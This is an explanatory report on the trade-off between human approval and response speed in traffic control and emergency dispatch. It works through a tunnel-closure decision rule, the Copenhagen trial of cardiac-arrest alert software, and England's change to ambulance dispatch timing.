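# Human Approval and Response Time in Traffic Control and Emergency Dispatch

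## What an approval step costs and what it buys

Automated systems in traffic control and emergency dispatch detect events such as stopped vehicles, cardiac arrests and earthquakes, and many can also respond by changing a road sign, sending an ambulance or braking a train. Some operators let the system respond on its own. Others require approval before action, so the system proposes an action and waits for a person to authorise it. That person can stop a mistake, such as closing a lane for a vehicle that has already driven off, but approval takes from a few seconds to many minutes, and people may be hurt during the wait. Human-factors engineers, who study how people work with machines, have written about this trade-off since at least the 1970s, at first mostly for submersibles, cockpits and process plants.

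### One emergency, second by second

On 23 March 2007 a truck blew a tyre and stopped in the left lane of the Burnley Tunnel in Melbourne. According to the Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Burnley Tunnel fire, 2007*, the control centre switched on a closed-lane signal and lowered the tunnel's speed limit. Another truck then ran into cars that were trying to get round the stationary one, and the fire and explosions that followed left three people dead and two injured. Even after a control centre acts, drivers need time to see a sign, believe it and slow down.

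Suppose software monitoring the tunnel cameras detects a similar breakdown. The times below are invented and measured in seconds after the truck stops.

| Step | With approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Software detects the stopped truck | 10 | 10 |
| Alert appears on the operator's screen | 12 | – |
| Operator notices it | 20 | – |
| Operator finishes checking the camera | 35 | – |
| Operator authorises the closure | 40 | – |
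| Signs change | 42 | 12 |
| Approaching traffic has slowed or changed lane | 60 | 30 |

Approval adds 30 seconds, and the check itself takes only half of that. The rest is spent displaying the alert, getting the operator's attention and registering the approval.

Whether 30 seconds matters depends on the time budget, which is the time between detecting an event and the last moment at which an action still helps. Suppose a vehicle that would hit the truck arrives at second 75. The signs take 2 seconds to change and drivers take 18 to react, so the command has to go out by second 55. Detection came at second 10, so the time budget is 45 seconds. Approval uses 30 of them, which leaves 15. If the operator is on the telephone for another 20 seconds, the command goes out 5 seconds too late.

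Investigators can sometimes work out afterwards how much time people had to act. In March 2024 the container ship Dali struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore and brought it down, killing six highway workers. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported on the collision in *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025). According to the German broadcaster DW's account of the findings, 1 minute 29 seconds passed between the notice to police to block traffic and the collision. Nobody warned the workers in time, and officials said they could have had long enough to drive to a part of the bridge that stayed up. The account includes no approval step, but a 30-second approval would have taken about a third of those 89 seconds, leaving at most 59 for the workers' drive.

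Aviation researchers have formalised this idea. Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) describe a 1999 analysis by Inagaki, who defined time criticality as the time after an abnormal event in which a person or machine must correct it. Their example is an engine failure just before the speed at which a pilot must commit to taking off. Inagaki's model gives the task to automation when the human cannot respond effectively in that time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on automated software development and security, expresses the same idea as a ratio, the decision window divided by the time a competent person needs for a review. If the ratio is below one, a person cannot approve each action in time. In the tunnel the ratio is 45 to 30, or 1.5, so approval is possible, but the ratio does not show whether it is worthwhile.

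### Four ways to share the decision

Operators have more choices than approval or no approval. Four arrangements cover most of the ground, and the tunnel shows how they differ.

Under approval before action, the signs stay as they are until the operator authorises the closure. With a veto window, the system announces that it will close the lane in, say, ten seconds, and does so unless the operator stops it. With action with later review, the signs change at once, and the operator then checks the camera and reopens the lane if it is clear. Under full automation with standing permission, the road authority permits the system in advance to close a lane whenever stated conditions hold, so nobody has to review each closure. Cases outside those conditions go to a person, which is called escalation.

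Much of the practical difference between approval and a veto window is what happens if the operator does nothing. The lane stays open under approval but closes when a veto window runs out. This outcome is usually called the time-out default, and it matters more than one might expect, as the arithmetic further on shows.

The best-known scale for ordering such arrangements comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles and their manipulators. It runs from level 1, where the human does everything, to level 10, where the computer decides whether to act, carries out the action and decides whether to tell the human. Approval before action is level 5, where the computer carries out its choice if the human approves. The veto window is level 6. Level 7, where the computer acts and then has to inform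 the human, fits action with later review. Levels 8 to 10, where the computer tells the human less and less, correspond to full automation. The scale has no level for standing permission as such, because it describes what happens at the moment of action and not who set the limits beforehand.

A single scale also can't show that a system is highly automated in one respect and hardly at all in another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore graded four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. The tunnel system with approval is close to fully automatic in sensing, analysis and operating the signs, and a person makes only the decision. Grading the functions separately suggests where designers could save time. If the alert arrives with the right camera picture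 open and the closure plan loaded, the operator still decides, but the 15-second check might take 5 seconds.

Recent writing on infrastructure uses different terms for much the same ideas. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) distinguishes four modes of oversight. A human "in the loop" must approve decisions, while one "on the loop" supervises and can override them. A human "out of the loop" has no routine part, and one "in command" sets the goals, limits and escalation thresholds within which the system works. Sharma and Pursiainen regard the difference between being in the loop and on the loop as the crucial one, because approval makes the human part of the decision itself.

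They suggest full automation for low-risk or time-critical tasks and approval for high-consequence decisions. For transport, they recommend supervision in routine running and approval or strategic command in emergencies. But the cases that matter here, such as a truck stopped in a tunnel, are both time-critical and high-consequence, so their advice calls for both full automation and approval. Choosing between the two requires someone to compare the harm from delay and the harm from a wrong decision on a common scale.

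### The decision rule

Sheridan and Parasuraman did part of this in *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000). They compared a human and a machine as detectors of failures, using each one's rate of misses and false alarms, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and how likely a failure was to begin with. As Parasuraman and Byrne point out, that analysis considered only accuracy and not speed. Adding the cost of delay, and comparing a system that acts alone with the same system plus a reviewer, gives a rule with six quantities:

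- *p* is the chance that the proposed action is right.
- *Cw* is the cost of a wrong action.
- *d* is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches.
- *r* is the share of right actions that the reviewer refuses.
- *Cm* is the cost of not acting when the situation called for action.
- *c(T)* is the cost of a delay of length *T*.

Without a reviewer, the system acts on every proposal at once. Each proposal is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and acting on a wrong one causes a loss of *Cw*. A reviewer stops a share *d* of the wrong proposals, so approval prevents an average loss of (1 − *p*) · *d* · *Cw* per proposal. The wrong proposals that the reviewer misses don't affect this comparison, because the system would have acted on them anyway.

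The costs all come from the right proposals. The reviewer lets most of them through, a share 1 − *r*, but late, at a cost of *c(T)* each. The remaining share *r* the reviewer refuses by mistake, and each of those costs the whole of *Cm*, as if the system had never noticed the event. Approval pays when the saving is larger than the two costs together:

(1 − *p*) · *d* · *Cw* > *p* · [(1 − *r*) · *c(T)* + *r* · *Cm*]

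This example applies the rule to an invented lane closure. Four proposals in five are right (*p* = 0.8). A wrong closure does 10 units of harm through the queue and the sudden braking it causes, and failing to close the lane for a real obstruction does 500. The reviewer catches 90% of wrong closures. Each second of delay does 0.05 units of harm. This is one ten-thousandth of the 500, so one can read it as a one-in-ten-thousand chance, each second, that the crash happens before the signs come on.

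The saving is 0.2 × 0.9 × 10 = 1.8 per proposed closure. If the reviewer wrongly refuses one right closure in a thousand (*r* = 0.1%), those refusals reduce the saving by 0.8 × 0.001 × 500 = 0.4, to 1.4. Each second of delay reduces it by about another 0.04 per proposal, since delay only affects the right proposals, so approval is worthwhile if it takes less than about 35 seconds. If the reviewer wrongly refuses three in a thousand (*r* = 0.3%), the refusals reduce the saving by 1.2, to 0.6, and approval has to take less than about 15 seconds.

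The 30-second approval in the tunnel timeline would therefore be worth having if the reviewer wrongly refused 0.1% of correct closures, but not if the reviewer wrongly refused 0.3%. At 0.45%, wrong refusals cancel the whole saving, so approval would not be worth having even if it took no time. These numbers are made up, but the sensitivity to wrong refusals is real enough. It comes from the ratio of 500 to 10. When missing a real event is fifty times worse than a false closure, even a small rate of wrong refusals can outweigh the benefit of approval.

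### False alerts

The value of *p* depends heavily on how many of the system's alerts are false, meaning warnings or proposed actions for an event that is not happening. The share of alerts that are true is the positive predictive value. It isn't quite the same as *p*, because the system can be right about the event and wrong about what to do, as when a truck has stopped, but in the other lane. The two are close for a system with one standard response to each kind of event.

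Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are true. It depends on how often vehicles stop as well as on how accurate the software is, though people often confuse it with accuracy in general. Suppose the software checks a stretch of road 10,000 times, and a vehicle has stopped in 10 of those checks. The software detects 9 of the 10 and raises a false alert in one out of every thousand clear checks, or about 10 in total. So 9 of its 19 alerts are true, a positive predictive value of 47%. On a road where vehicles stop ten times as often, the same software would detect 90 stoppages and still raise about 10 false alerts, so its positive predictive value would be 90%.

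The longest approval that still pays moves with it. With all the other numbers from the lane closure held fixed:

| Share of proposals that are right (*p*) | Reviewer wrongly refuses 0.1% | Reviewer wrongly refuses 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 170 seconds | about 150 seconds |
| 80% | about 35 seconds | about 15 seconds |
| 90% | about 10 seconds | never pays |
| 95% | never pays | never pays |

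An approval step that made sense when an operator installed a system can come to do more harm than good as the system improves, even if nothing else changes. A step that did more harm than good can also become worthwhile if the system moves to a quieter road.

### What the reviewer can and cannot tell apart

The reviewer's *d* and *r* are linked, although the example has so far treated them as separate. In signal detection theory, the standard account of decisions under noisy evidence, a reviewer sets a cutoff and refuses only when the evidence against the alert is stronger than that. A stricter reviewer sets a lower cutoff, and so catches more wrong actions but also refuses more right ones.

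Suppose the camera evidence for real and false stoppages forms two bell curves three standard deviations apart, a fairly clear difference. A reviewer strict enough to catch 90% of wrong closures will also refuse about 4% of right ones. The losses from those refusals come to around 17 per proposal, against a saving of 1.8. If the reviewer is lenient enough to refuse only 0.1% of right closures, the catch rate drops to about 46%, and the longest worthwhile approval time drops from 35 seconds to about 13. The reviewer in the worked example, who catches 90% and wrongly refuses 0.1%, has remarkably good evidence.

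Once the request is on the screen, the operator should approve it unless they can see that the lane is empty. Refusing a closure when the truck is there costs 500, and allowing one when it isn't costs 10, so the operator should refuse only when the chance that the truck is there is below about 2%.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), which deals with systems that select and engage targets, explains that a rational person uses one cutoff when the system reports a target and another when it reports noise. The more capable the system, the more readily that person should go along with it. Operators who rarely overrule a good system may therefore be behaving correctly, but they will also catch fewer of its remaining errors. This lowers *d* at the same time as a rising *p* weakens the case for approval.

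### When nobody answers

The rule as written assumes that the reviewer always replies. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) addresses the same gap in an earlier model by Horvitz, which was built around a scheduling assistant called LookOut. LookOut could act, hold back or ask the user, but Horvitz's analysis did not cover what happens when the user doesn't answer in time. When waiting does no harm, the later paper's model yields the same choices as Horvitz's. The best strategy changes as waiting becomes more harmful.

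The effect is large in the lane-closure case. Suppose the operator misses one request in a hundred, and the lane stays open by default when a request times out. Unanswered requests for real stoppages then add an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.01 × 500 = 4 per proposal, while even a perfect reviewer could prevent a loss of only 2. If the default is to close the lane, the approval step becomes a veto window, and a missed request causes some delay instead of the full loss of 500. That delay still counts, and the length of the window replaces *T* in the rule.

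Acting first and reviewing later reduces a different term, *Cw*. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* ranks reversibility as the most important criterion for how far to automate, because it "converts an error into a cost". A lane closure is easy to reverse. If an operator reopens wrongly closed lanes quickly enough to cut the cost of a wrong closure from 10 to 2, the most that approval can save falls to 0.36 per proposal with a 90% catch rate. Wrong refusals cost 0.4 even at a rate of one in a thousand, so approval is not worthwhile, however quick it is. An ambulance sent to the wrong address is harder to undo, because it is unavailable elsewhere in the meantime, and an alarm that has sent a crowd running is harder still.

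### What the rule leaves out

The rule has no term for the reviewer's workload. Each request takes attention from other work, and requests can pile up, as they did when robotaxis requested confirmation at dark traffic lights in San Francisco in 2025. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a continuous stream of alerts can delay responses and cause misreadings and decision fatigue. In the rule, these other requests raise *T* and *r* and lower *d* for the request on the screen. Bainbridge had already argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operator when the design leaves that operator responsible for abnormal conditions.

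*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) weighs the cost of reviewing an action against the expected harm of leaving it unreviewed. That harm grows with the share of actions that nobody reviews, because errors feed into later actions. This could happen in traffic control if a wrong closure caused a queue that the software then mistook for another incident. In the book's example of a low-stakes system, where the harm per action is a third of the review cost, the best policy is to review about a fifth of the actions, which a rule that considers one proposal at a time cannot produce. This result supports graded autonomy, which means giving a system more or less freedom depending on the action, the situation and the system's own certainty.

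Sharma and Pursiainen observe that delegating operational decisions blurs responsibility among designers, operators, infrastructure owners and the system itself. An approval step makes a named person responsible for the decision, which a family or a court may want. The value of this depends on whether that person had a real choice. An operator who has five seconds, no camera view and a record of agreeing with every alert contributes little to the decision by approving it.

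Legitimacy also matters, because it concerns who has the right to decide. Closing a motorway or telling a city to take shelter exercises public authority, and people may reasonably want an official to exercise it even when a machine would do slightly better on average. Standing permission can meet some of this demand, since an official grants it openly and in advance. Legal duties of oversight may determine whether approval is required, regardless of how it affects outcomes.

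The hardest omission to repair is the rare catastrophic error. *Cw* is an average, and the few hundred closures it is based on may include no disasters. Suppose that one wrong closure in a thousand diverts traffic into a smoke-filled tunnel, at a cost of 10,000. This alone doubles *Cw* from 10 to about 20 and raises the longest worthwhile approval time, with 0.1% wrong refusals, from 35 seconds to about 80. Since one proposal in five is wrong, such an event would happen about once in 5,000 proposals, so an operator could run the system for a long time with *Cw* set at half its true value. A longer approval also helps only if the reviewer would recognise the danger. Sharma and Pursiainen expect automated systems to behave unpredictably in conditions their rules don't adequately cover, but they also note that stress, overload and bias degrade human judgement in a crisis. A reviewer who catches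 90% of ordinary errors may be less reliable with an error that neither the designers nor the operator has seen before.

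## Cardiac arrest alerts and the dispatcher's decision in Copenhagen

From September 2018 to the end of 2019, Copenhagen's emergency medical service ran a randomised trial of software that analysed emergency calls as they happened and alerted the dispatcher when the patient's heart seemed to have stopped. The dispatcher then decided what to send. The software recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and sooner. But the trial did not show that dispatchers did better on the calls where they saw its alerts.

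### Why recognition during the call matters

When a heart stops outside a hospital, the caller is often the only person who can help in the first few minutes. A dispatcher who realises what has happened can talk the caller through chest compressions (cardiopulmonary resuscitation, or CPR) and tell someone to fetch a defibrillator, but these instructions come late or not at all if the dispatcher mistakes the arrest for a faint or a seizure. The chance of survival falls by 10% for every minute without CPR, according to UA.News' *Training of bystanders and rescuers did not improve survival rates*, which relays a 2026 report by the American health news site STAT.

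The signs of cardiac arrest are easy to misread over the telephone. Kirby, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Features of Emergency Medical System calls*, reviewed 32 studies and found that the main difficulty was judging the patient's breathing. A person in cardiac arrest may still gasp, which doctors call agonal breathing, and a caller may report this as breathing. In one of the studies, callers also gave conflicting information about whether the patient was conscious in 54% of the arrests that dispatchers missed.

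When Region Hovedstaden, the regional authority for Copenhagen, began working with Corti, then a new Danish technology company, it estimated that roughly 230 of the region's 1,300 or so cardiac arrests a year went unrecognised during the emergency call. By its estimate, callers recognised about 30% of all the arrests unaided, and staff on the emergency line recognised about 73% of the rest.

### How the alert worked

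*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes the software as two models in sequence. A neural network transcribed the call, and a classifier then estimated the probability that the patient was in cardiac arrest. The software repeated the estimate for every second of the call, using everything said up to that point. When the probability passed a preset threshold, the software could show an alert. It gave no reason for the alert and could not ask the caller questions.

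The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics with six weeks of training in handling emergency calls. The alert appeared conspicuously on the dispatcher's main screen without blocking other work. The dispatcher could ignore the alert, in which case it had no effect, or act on it, which under the trial's protocol meant immediately sending an ambulance and a second vehicle with a physician on board.

This is approval before action, but the dispatcher who gave the approval was already on the call and could send the same vehicles without an alert. So an alert could help only when they would otherwise have missed the arrest or recognised it later.

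Tests on recorded calls suggested that this would happen often. Puticiu, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, summarise an earlier study of 108,607 Copenhagen calls, in which the software recognised 84.1% of arrests and the dispatchers 72.5%. The software took a median of 44 seconds to recognise an arrest, and the dispatchers took 54.

### What the trial found

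*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reported the trial. The service received 226,130 calls during the period, but the software processed only 169,049 of them because its servers were too small for the load. It flagged 5,847 calls as suspected arrests, of which 5,242 were eligible for randomisation. Dispatchers saw the alerts in one group, while in the other the software recorded the time of each alert but kept it hidden.

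The researchers then excluded 4,588 of the randomised calls, mostly because the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry showed no arrest. They also left out calls where CPR had already begun, since the caller already knew the patient was in cardiac arrest. That left 654 confirmed arrests.

| Outcome | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
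| Mean time to the software's alert | 1.39 minutes | 1.33 minutes |
| Mean time to the dispatcher's recognition | about 1.7 minutes | about 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Mean time to CPR instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes |

None of the differences was statistically significant (for recognition, P = .15). The paper's sentence on time to recognition swaps the two groups' counts of recognised arrests, giving 304 for the alert group and 296 for the control group. The two mean times are only about a second apart, so the swap doesn't affect the finding.

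When dispatchers saw an alert for a real cardiac arrest, they recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds later. When the alert was hidden, they recognised it an average of 22 seconds after the alert would have appeared. So they seem to have recognised arrests at about the same point in the conversation whether or not they saw an alert.

Blomberg and colleagues also compared the software with the dispatchers over all 169,049 processed calls, which included 1,110 confirmed arrests. The software recognised 85.0% of the arrests (its sensitivity), and the dispatchers recognised 77.5%. But only 17.8% of the software's alerts were correct (its positive predictive value), compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' suspicions. The software wrongly flagged 2.6% of the calls that were not arrests, and the dispatchers 0.4%. Because fewer than 1% of calls were arrests, this amounts to about 4,400 false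 alerts from the software and about 700 false suspicions from the dispatchers.

### How much the null result can bear

Dispatchers recognised 77.5% of arrests across all calls but 90.5% in the control group, where they received no alerts. The control group's rate was higher because only calls that the software had flagged were randomised, and arrests that software can detect from the conversation are usually easy for dispatchers to recognise too.

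The researchers had sized the trial to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, based on the gap between software and dispatchers in the earlier study. But dispatchers in the control group recognised 90.5% of arrests, so even perfect recognition would have been a gain of only 9.5 points. The trial also included 654 arrests instead of the planned 712.

The observed gain was 2.6 percentage points. A standard 95% confidence interval calculated from the published counts runs from about 2 points worse to about 7 points better. The alerts may have had no effect, or they may have helped dispatchers recognize more than half of the arrests they would otherwise have missed. Detecting a true gain of 2.6 points with the usual 80% power would take about 1,700 arrests in each group, or about seven years of Copenhagen calls at the trial's pace.

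Time to recognition had room to improve, since a dispatcher who followed every alert at once would have saved about 20 seconds. The published means and spreads give an interval for the alerts' effect from about 16 seconds slower to 14 seconds faster, which rules out a gain of 20 seconds but not one of 10.

Blomberg and colleagues also mention that the same dispatchers handled calls with and without alerts, so they may have learned from the alerts and become better at recognizing cardiac arrest without them. This would have hidden some of the benefit. The results are good evidence that dispatchers did not routinely act on alerts as soon as they appeared, but weak evidence that the alerts had no effect on recognition.

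### What automatic dispatch would have meant

In the trial, dispatchers missed 22 cardiac arrests with the alert on the screen and 32 with the alert hidden. If every alert had sent the full response without waiting for a dispatcher, it would have gone to all 54 patients.

Sending the full response to every alert would have meant sending it to more false alerts. The randomised calls included 4,283 false alerts, and dispatchers had sent less than the full response to 1,519 of them. Sending it every time would have raised the number of ambulances dispatched by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968, or about 28 additional full responses for each additional arrest recognised. The 600 arrests that dispatchers did recognise would also have had a response about 20 seconds sooner.

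Blomberg and colleagues made this estimate after the trial, and it assumes that every alert is obeyed. Nobody tested how letting the software send the vehicles would affect ambulance waiting times or the dispatchers' vigilance.

The ratio may also be higher than 28 to one. According to the paper, the other 2,764 false alerts had received a full response anyway, yet dispatchers wrongly suspected an arrest in only about 700 calls. "Full response" may mean an ambulance with lights and sirens, which dispatchers send to many emergencies that are not cardiac arrests. If so, automatic dispatch would also have added the physician's vehicle to many of those 2,764 calls, and the estimate doesn't include these extra dispatches.

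The benefit may be smaller too. A dispatcher who fails to recognise an arrest can still send a fast ambulance, because an unconscious patient is urgent whatever the cause. If the missed arrests received the full response as often as the false alerts did, automatic dispatch would have changed the vehicles sent to only about 19 of the 54 patients.

More important, an ambulance crew can't start chest compressions until it arrives. Recognising an arrest during the call helps mainly because the caller can start them sooner, and for that the dispatcher has to believe the alert and give instructions. In the trial, dispatchers gave CPR instructions in 414 of the 600 arrests they recognised. Some of the other 186 callers couldn't reach the patient, and others may not have needed instructions, since a quarter of all callers were healthcare staff. Even so, dispatchers recognised an arrest but gave no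 instructions far more often than they failed to recognise one.

Whether one extra recognition justifies 28 extra full responses depends on how many lives recognition saves, which the trial did not measure. If recognition during the call raised a patient's chance of survival by 5 percentage points, for example, the 54 extra recognitions would save two or three people, with about 560 extra full responses for each person saved. A service with idle ambulances might be more willing to accept that than one with patients already waiting.

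### Why dispatchers did not follow the alerts

Blomberg and colleagues attribute the result to dispatchers not complying with the alerts, and say that in hindsight they should have given the dispatchers more education. The 22 arrests that dispatchers missed with an alert on the screen fit this explanation. Under the decision rule, they amount to a wrong-refusal rate of about 7%, which is high when each refusal may result in a death.

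But dispatchers also had good reason to discount the alerts, because more than four in five were false. When the dispatcher had already recognised an arrest, a true alert added nothing. The alerts that could have changed the response were the 54 for missed arrests and the 1,519 false ones where the dispatcher had sent less than the full response. At most one in 29 of these was real, so a dispatcher who had talked to the caller and thought it was not an arrest would have been right to think an alert was probably false.

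As with the lane closure, an alert that is probably false can still be worth following, here if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as sending an unnecessary full response. But dispatchers who aren't told to follow every alert will tend to decide by whether they believe each one. The trial protocol specified what dispatchers should do if they followed an alert, but it let them ignore alerts and set no standard for when to do so.

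Hildt points out that nobody has studied the reasons directly. She thinks plausible reasons are poor communication, poor training, lack of trust and the number of false alerts. She adds that dispatchers couldn't tell whether an alert was right, because the software gave no explanation. The researchers recorded what share of alerts dispatchers heeded, but the published results don't include it.

The remedy depends on which account is right. If dispatchers were wrong to distrust the alerts, training would help, but it would not make the alerts more accurate. Dispatchers who followed every alert would produce the 28 extra responses per arrest. If the distrust was reasonable, the software has to become more selective, which Blomberg and colleagues also recommend. The simplest way to do this is to raise the alert threshold, but the software would then miss more arrests. It would also flag the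 remaining ones later, because it would need to process more of the call before passing the threshold.

It might have been better to give dispatchers an option between ignoring an alert and sending everything. An alert could prompt the dispatcher to ask the caller again about breathing, perhaps while showing the words that raised the score. The question takes a few seconds and doesn't tie up a vehicle, so asking would be worthwhile even when only one alert in 29 is real.

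A second question might also help with arrests that the software and the dispatchers both miss, because both relied on what the caller said and only the dispatcher could ask for more. Hildt notes that both missed the same patients, though the software missed fewer. The counts support this. Dispatchers recognised 92% of the flagged arrests in the trial. If they did as well on all the arrests that the software flagged, those would account for practically every arrest they recognised, so they can have recognised very few that the software missed.

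### Studies and deployments since the trial

Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, searched the literature up to August 2026 and found only two randomised trials of AI in emergency medical dispatch. The Copenhagen trial was the only one on cardiac arrest, as the other tested software for ranking patients when ambulances were short. The reviewers judged the Copenhagen trial to have "some concerns" for bias, a better rating than they gave the other trial.

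The observational studies since then have mostly confirmed that the software is fast and that its alerts are usually false. Byrsell and colleagues examined 851 calls about confirmed arrests. Lee and colleagues report that the software recognised 86% of them, at a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 for dispatchers. In a 2023 study of the software's errors after the service had put it into use, Blomberg's group found that only 17.1% of its alerts were true, a slightly smaller share than in the trial. The arrests it missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing or a language barrier. Kirby and colleagues had found that misreported breathing causes dispatchers to miss arrests too.

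The trial validated the software's ability to recognise arrests, but it found no significant benefit from showing the alerts to dispatchers. In a 2025 review, Puticiu and colleagues misread this result, writing that the trial "further validated" real-time support and citing the 93.1% and 90.5% as evidence. *Cardiac Arrest*, another 2025 review, reports the same two percentages as showing no significant improvement.

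Seattle's fire department tried Corti's software on cardiac arrest calls some years ago but now uses its live prompts for a different purpose. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that since December 2023 the prompts have suggested which callers with minor problems a dispatcher could transfer to a nurse line. The dispatcher decides, and the department doesn't penalise anyone for ignoring a prompt. Transfers rose by 32%, so dispatchers may be following some of the prompts, but there was no control group. Michael Sayre, the department's medical director and a co-author of the Copenhagen trial, had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent with one another, but said in 2025 that they had not. He wants to use the system on more serious calls next.

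Two other recent systems are for the stage after recognition, when the caller needs instructions, and neither decides whether to send an ambulance. Sensible Medicine's *ChatCPR*, an account by one of the study's leaders, describes an AI agent that coaches callers through CPR. It did better than human dispatchers in every comparison on past emergency calls, but the researchers haven't tried it on live ones. HK01's *騰訊急救AI實時校準CPR標準 助救心臟驟停者創內地首例* describes a system in Kashgar, in western China, that analyses video of the rescuer's chest compressions and prompts the dispatcher to correct them.

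The nearest thing to automatic dispatch is in western Sweden, where the Västra Götaland region automatically sends drones carrying defibrillators alongside an ambulance whenever a cardiac arrest is suspected. Tech.eu's *Everdrone helps save another life with drone-delivered defibrillator in Sweden* (2026) describes this system and a case from September 2026 in which two neighbours noticed the drone and came to help. One fetched the defibrillator, the other helped with CPR, and the patient survived. The automatic launch works like standing permission, but the report does not suggest that software decides which calls count as suspected arrests.

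A drone is a good candidate for automatic dispatch because a wasted flight takes no ambulance or physician away from another patient. Lee and colleagues describe a model that predicts how soon the ambulance will arrive, so that a drone flies only when it is likely to help. Its developers estimated that it could cut the median response time from 5.8 to 3.9 minutes with up to 30% fewer flights, but they have tested it only on past data.

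## Taking longer to assess ambulance calls in England

For years, ambulance services in England sent vehicles early, usually before the call handler knew what was wrong. They did this on a far larger scale than automatic dispatch in Copenhagen would have. Between 2015 and 2017 they stopped doing it for most calls and gave call handlers up to four minutes to assess the patient first. Ambulances typically reached seriously ill patients no later than before, and the longest waits for those patients became shorter.

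### The 60-second clock

English ambulance services have had response-time targets since 1974. By 2015 they sorted calls to 999, the emergency number, into three main groups. Red 1, about 3% of calls, covered the most immediate threats to life, such as cardiac arrest. Red 2, another 40–45%, covered other possible emergencies, such as severe chest pain. The rest were Green and had no national target. Services had to reach 75% of Red 1 and Red 2 patients within eight minutes.

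For Red 1 calls, the clock started when the call connected. For every other call, it started when the handler identified the problem, when a dispatcher assigned a vehicle, or after 60 seconds, whichever came first. Handlers identified the problem within 60 seconds in only 5% of Red 2 calls, according to *Ambulance Response Programme* (2017), a paper for NHS England's board. So the clock was nearly always running while the handler was asking questions, and a dispatcher who waited for the answers lost part of the eight minutes.

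The handler's assessment works like approval before action because it can stop an unnecessary or unsuitable dispatch. The 60-second clock acted as a time-out, after which the default was to dispatch.

*Ambulance Response Programme* (Turner, Jacques and colleagues, 2017), the University of Sheffield's evaluation of the change, describes how services adapted to the clock. Dispatchers sent several vehicles to one call and stood some down on the way. They also sent paramedics in cars to stop the clock, even when the patient needed an ambulance to get to hospital. That patient might then wait a long time for one. All these vehicles were unavailable to the next caller, and some Green patients waited for hours.

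Most patients gained little from a faster response. Turner and colleagues cite a British study of 12,319 patients with apparently life-threatening emergencies, which found no difference in death rates when the response took longer than eight minutes. Cardiac arrest is the exception, but it accounts for only 0.6% of 999 calls. Death rates don't measure other harm from waiting, such as more time in pain. Still, these findings suggest that the harm from a short delay, *c(T)* in the decision rule, is small for most callers and very large for a few.

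### Four minutes for most calls, none for a few

The new policy was called "dispatch on disposition", where the disposition is the handler's conclusion about what the patient needs. In February 2015 the London and South Western services began allowing up to 180 seconds before the clock started on any call except Red 1. Four more services joined in October 2015. South Western also tried limits of 240 and 300 seconds, and from October 2016 almost every service in England used a maximum of 240. The clock still starts earlier if the handler identifies the problem or a dispatcher assigns a vehicle.

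The choice of 240 seconds came largely from data on how long assessments take:

| Time since the call began | South Western, Red 2 calls assessed | Yorkshire, Red calls assessed | London, Red calls assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 5% | 10% | 2% |
| 120 seconds | 32% | 57% | 42% |
| 180 seconds | 56% | 84% | 77% |
| 240 seconds | 72% | 93% | 91% |
| 300 seconds | 81% | 96% | 96% |

With each extra minute, call handlers settle fewer additional calls, while all the unsettled ones wait longer. When South Western extended its assessment time to 300 seconds in December 2015, it reached fewer Red patients within 19 minutes, and its longest Red 2 waits began to grow. This is weak evidence of harm because it covers one service over one winter, although the analysis adjusted for season and demand.

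To protect the most urgent patients, services added "nature of call" questions at the start. These give standing permission to send a vehicle immediately for a few calls, while dispatch for the rest is deliberately delayed. Handlers first ask three questions about consciousness and breathing. If the patient isn't breathing, or is unconscious with noisy breathing, a vehicle goes at once. The handler then asks what happened and picks a heading from a list. Choking and drowning also trigger an immediate dispatch.

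Choosing which calls should qualify for early dispatch is difficult. South Central found that these triggers caught only 46% of its Red 1 calls. Adding four headings (breathing problems, fits, strokes, and unconsciousness without noisy breathing) raised the share to 77%. But in pooled figures from four services, covering 845,350 calls, the original triggers applied to under 3% of calls and the four extra headings to another 21%. Only about one in 240 of the calls under those extra headings was a cardiac arrest. Many of these patients would have needed an ambulance anyway, so the main drawback is that dispatchers choose vehicles with less information. Still, a standing permission that covers a quarter of all calls partly restores the old system.

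### How an early ambulance delays the next patient

Suppose a town has two ambulances at its base, four minutes' drive from every address, and the next nearest ambulance is 14 minutes away. At 0:00 someone calls about a dizzy relative, and at 0:30 someone else calls about a fall. Each assessment takes three minutes. The dizzy patient turns out to need an ambulance soon, but the patient who fell can safely wait an hour. At 6:00 a third caller reports a man who isn't breathing, and the handler recognises a cardiac arrest within 30 seconds.

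| Event | Vehicles sent after 60 seconds | Vehicles sent after assessment |
|---|---|---|
| First ambulance leaves for the dizzy patient | 1:00 | 3:00 |
| Second ambulance leaves for the fall | 1:30 | Stays at base |
| Nearest free ambulance leaves for the cardiac arrest | 6:30, from 14 minutes away | 6:30, from the base |
| Ambulance reaches the cardiac arrest | 20:30 | 10:30 |

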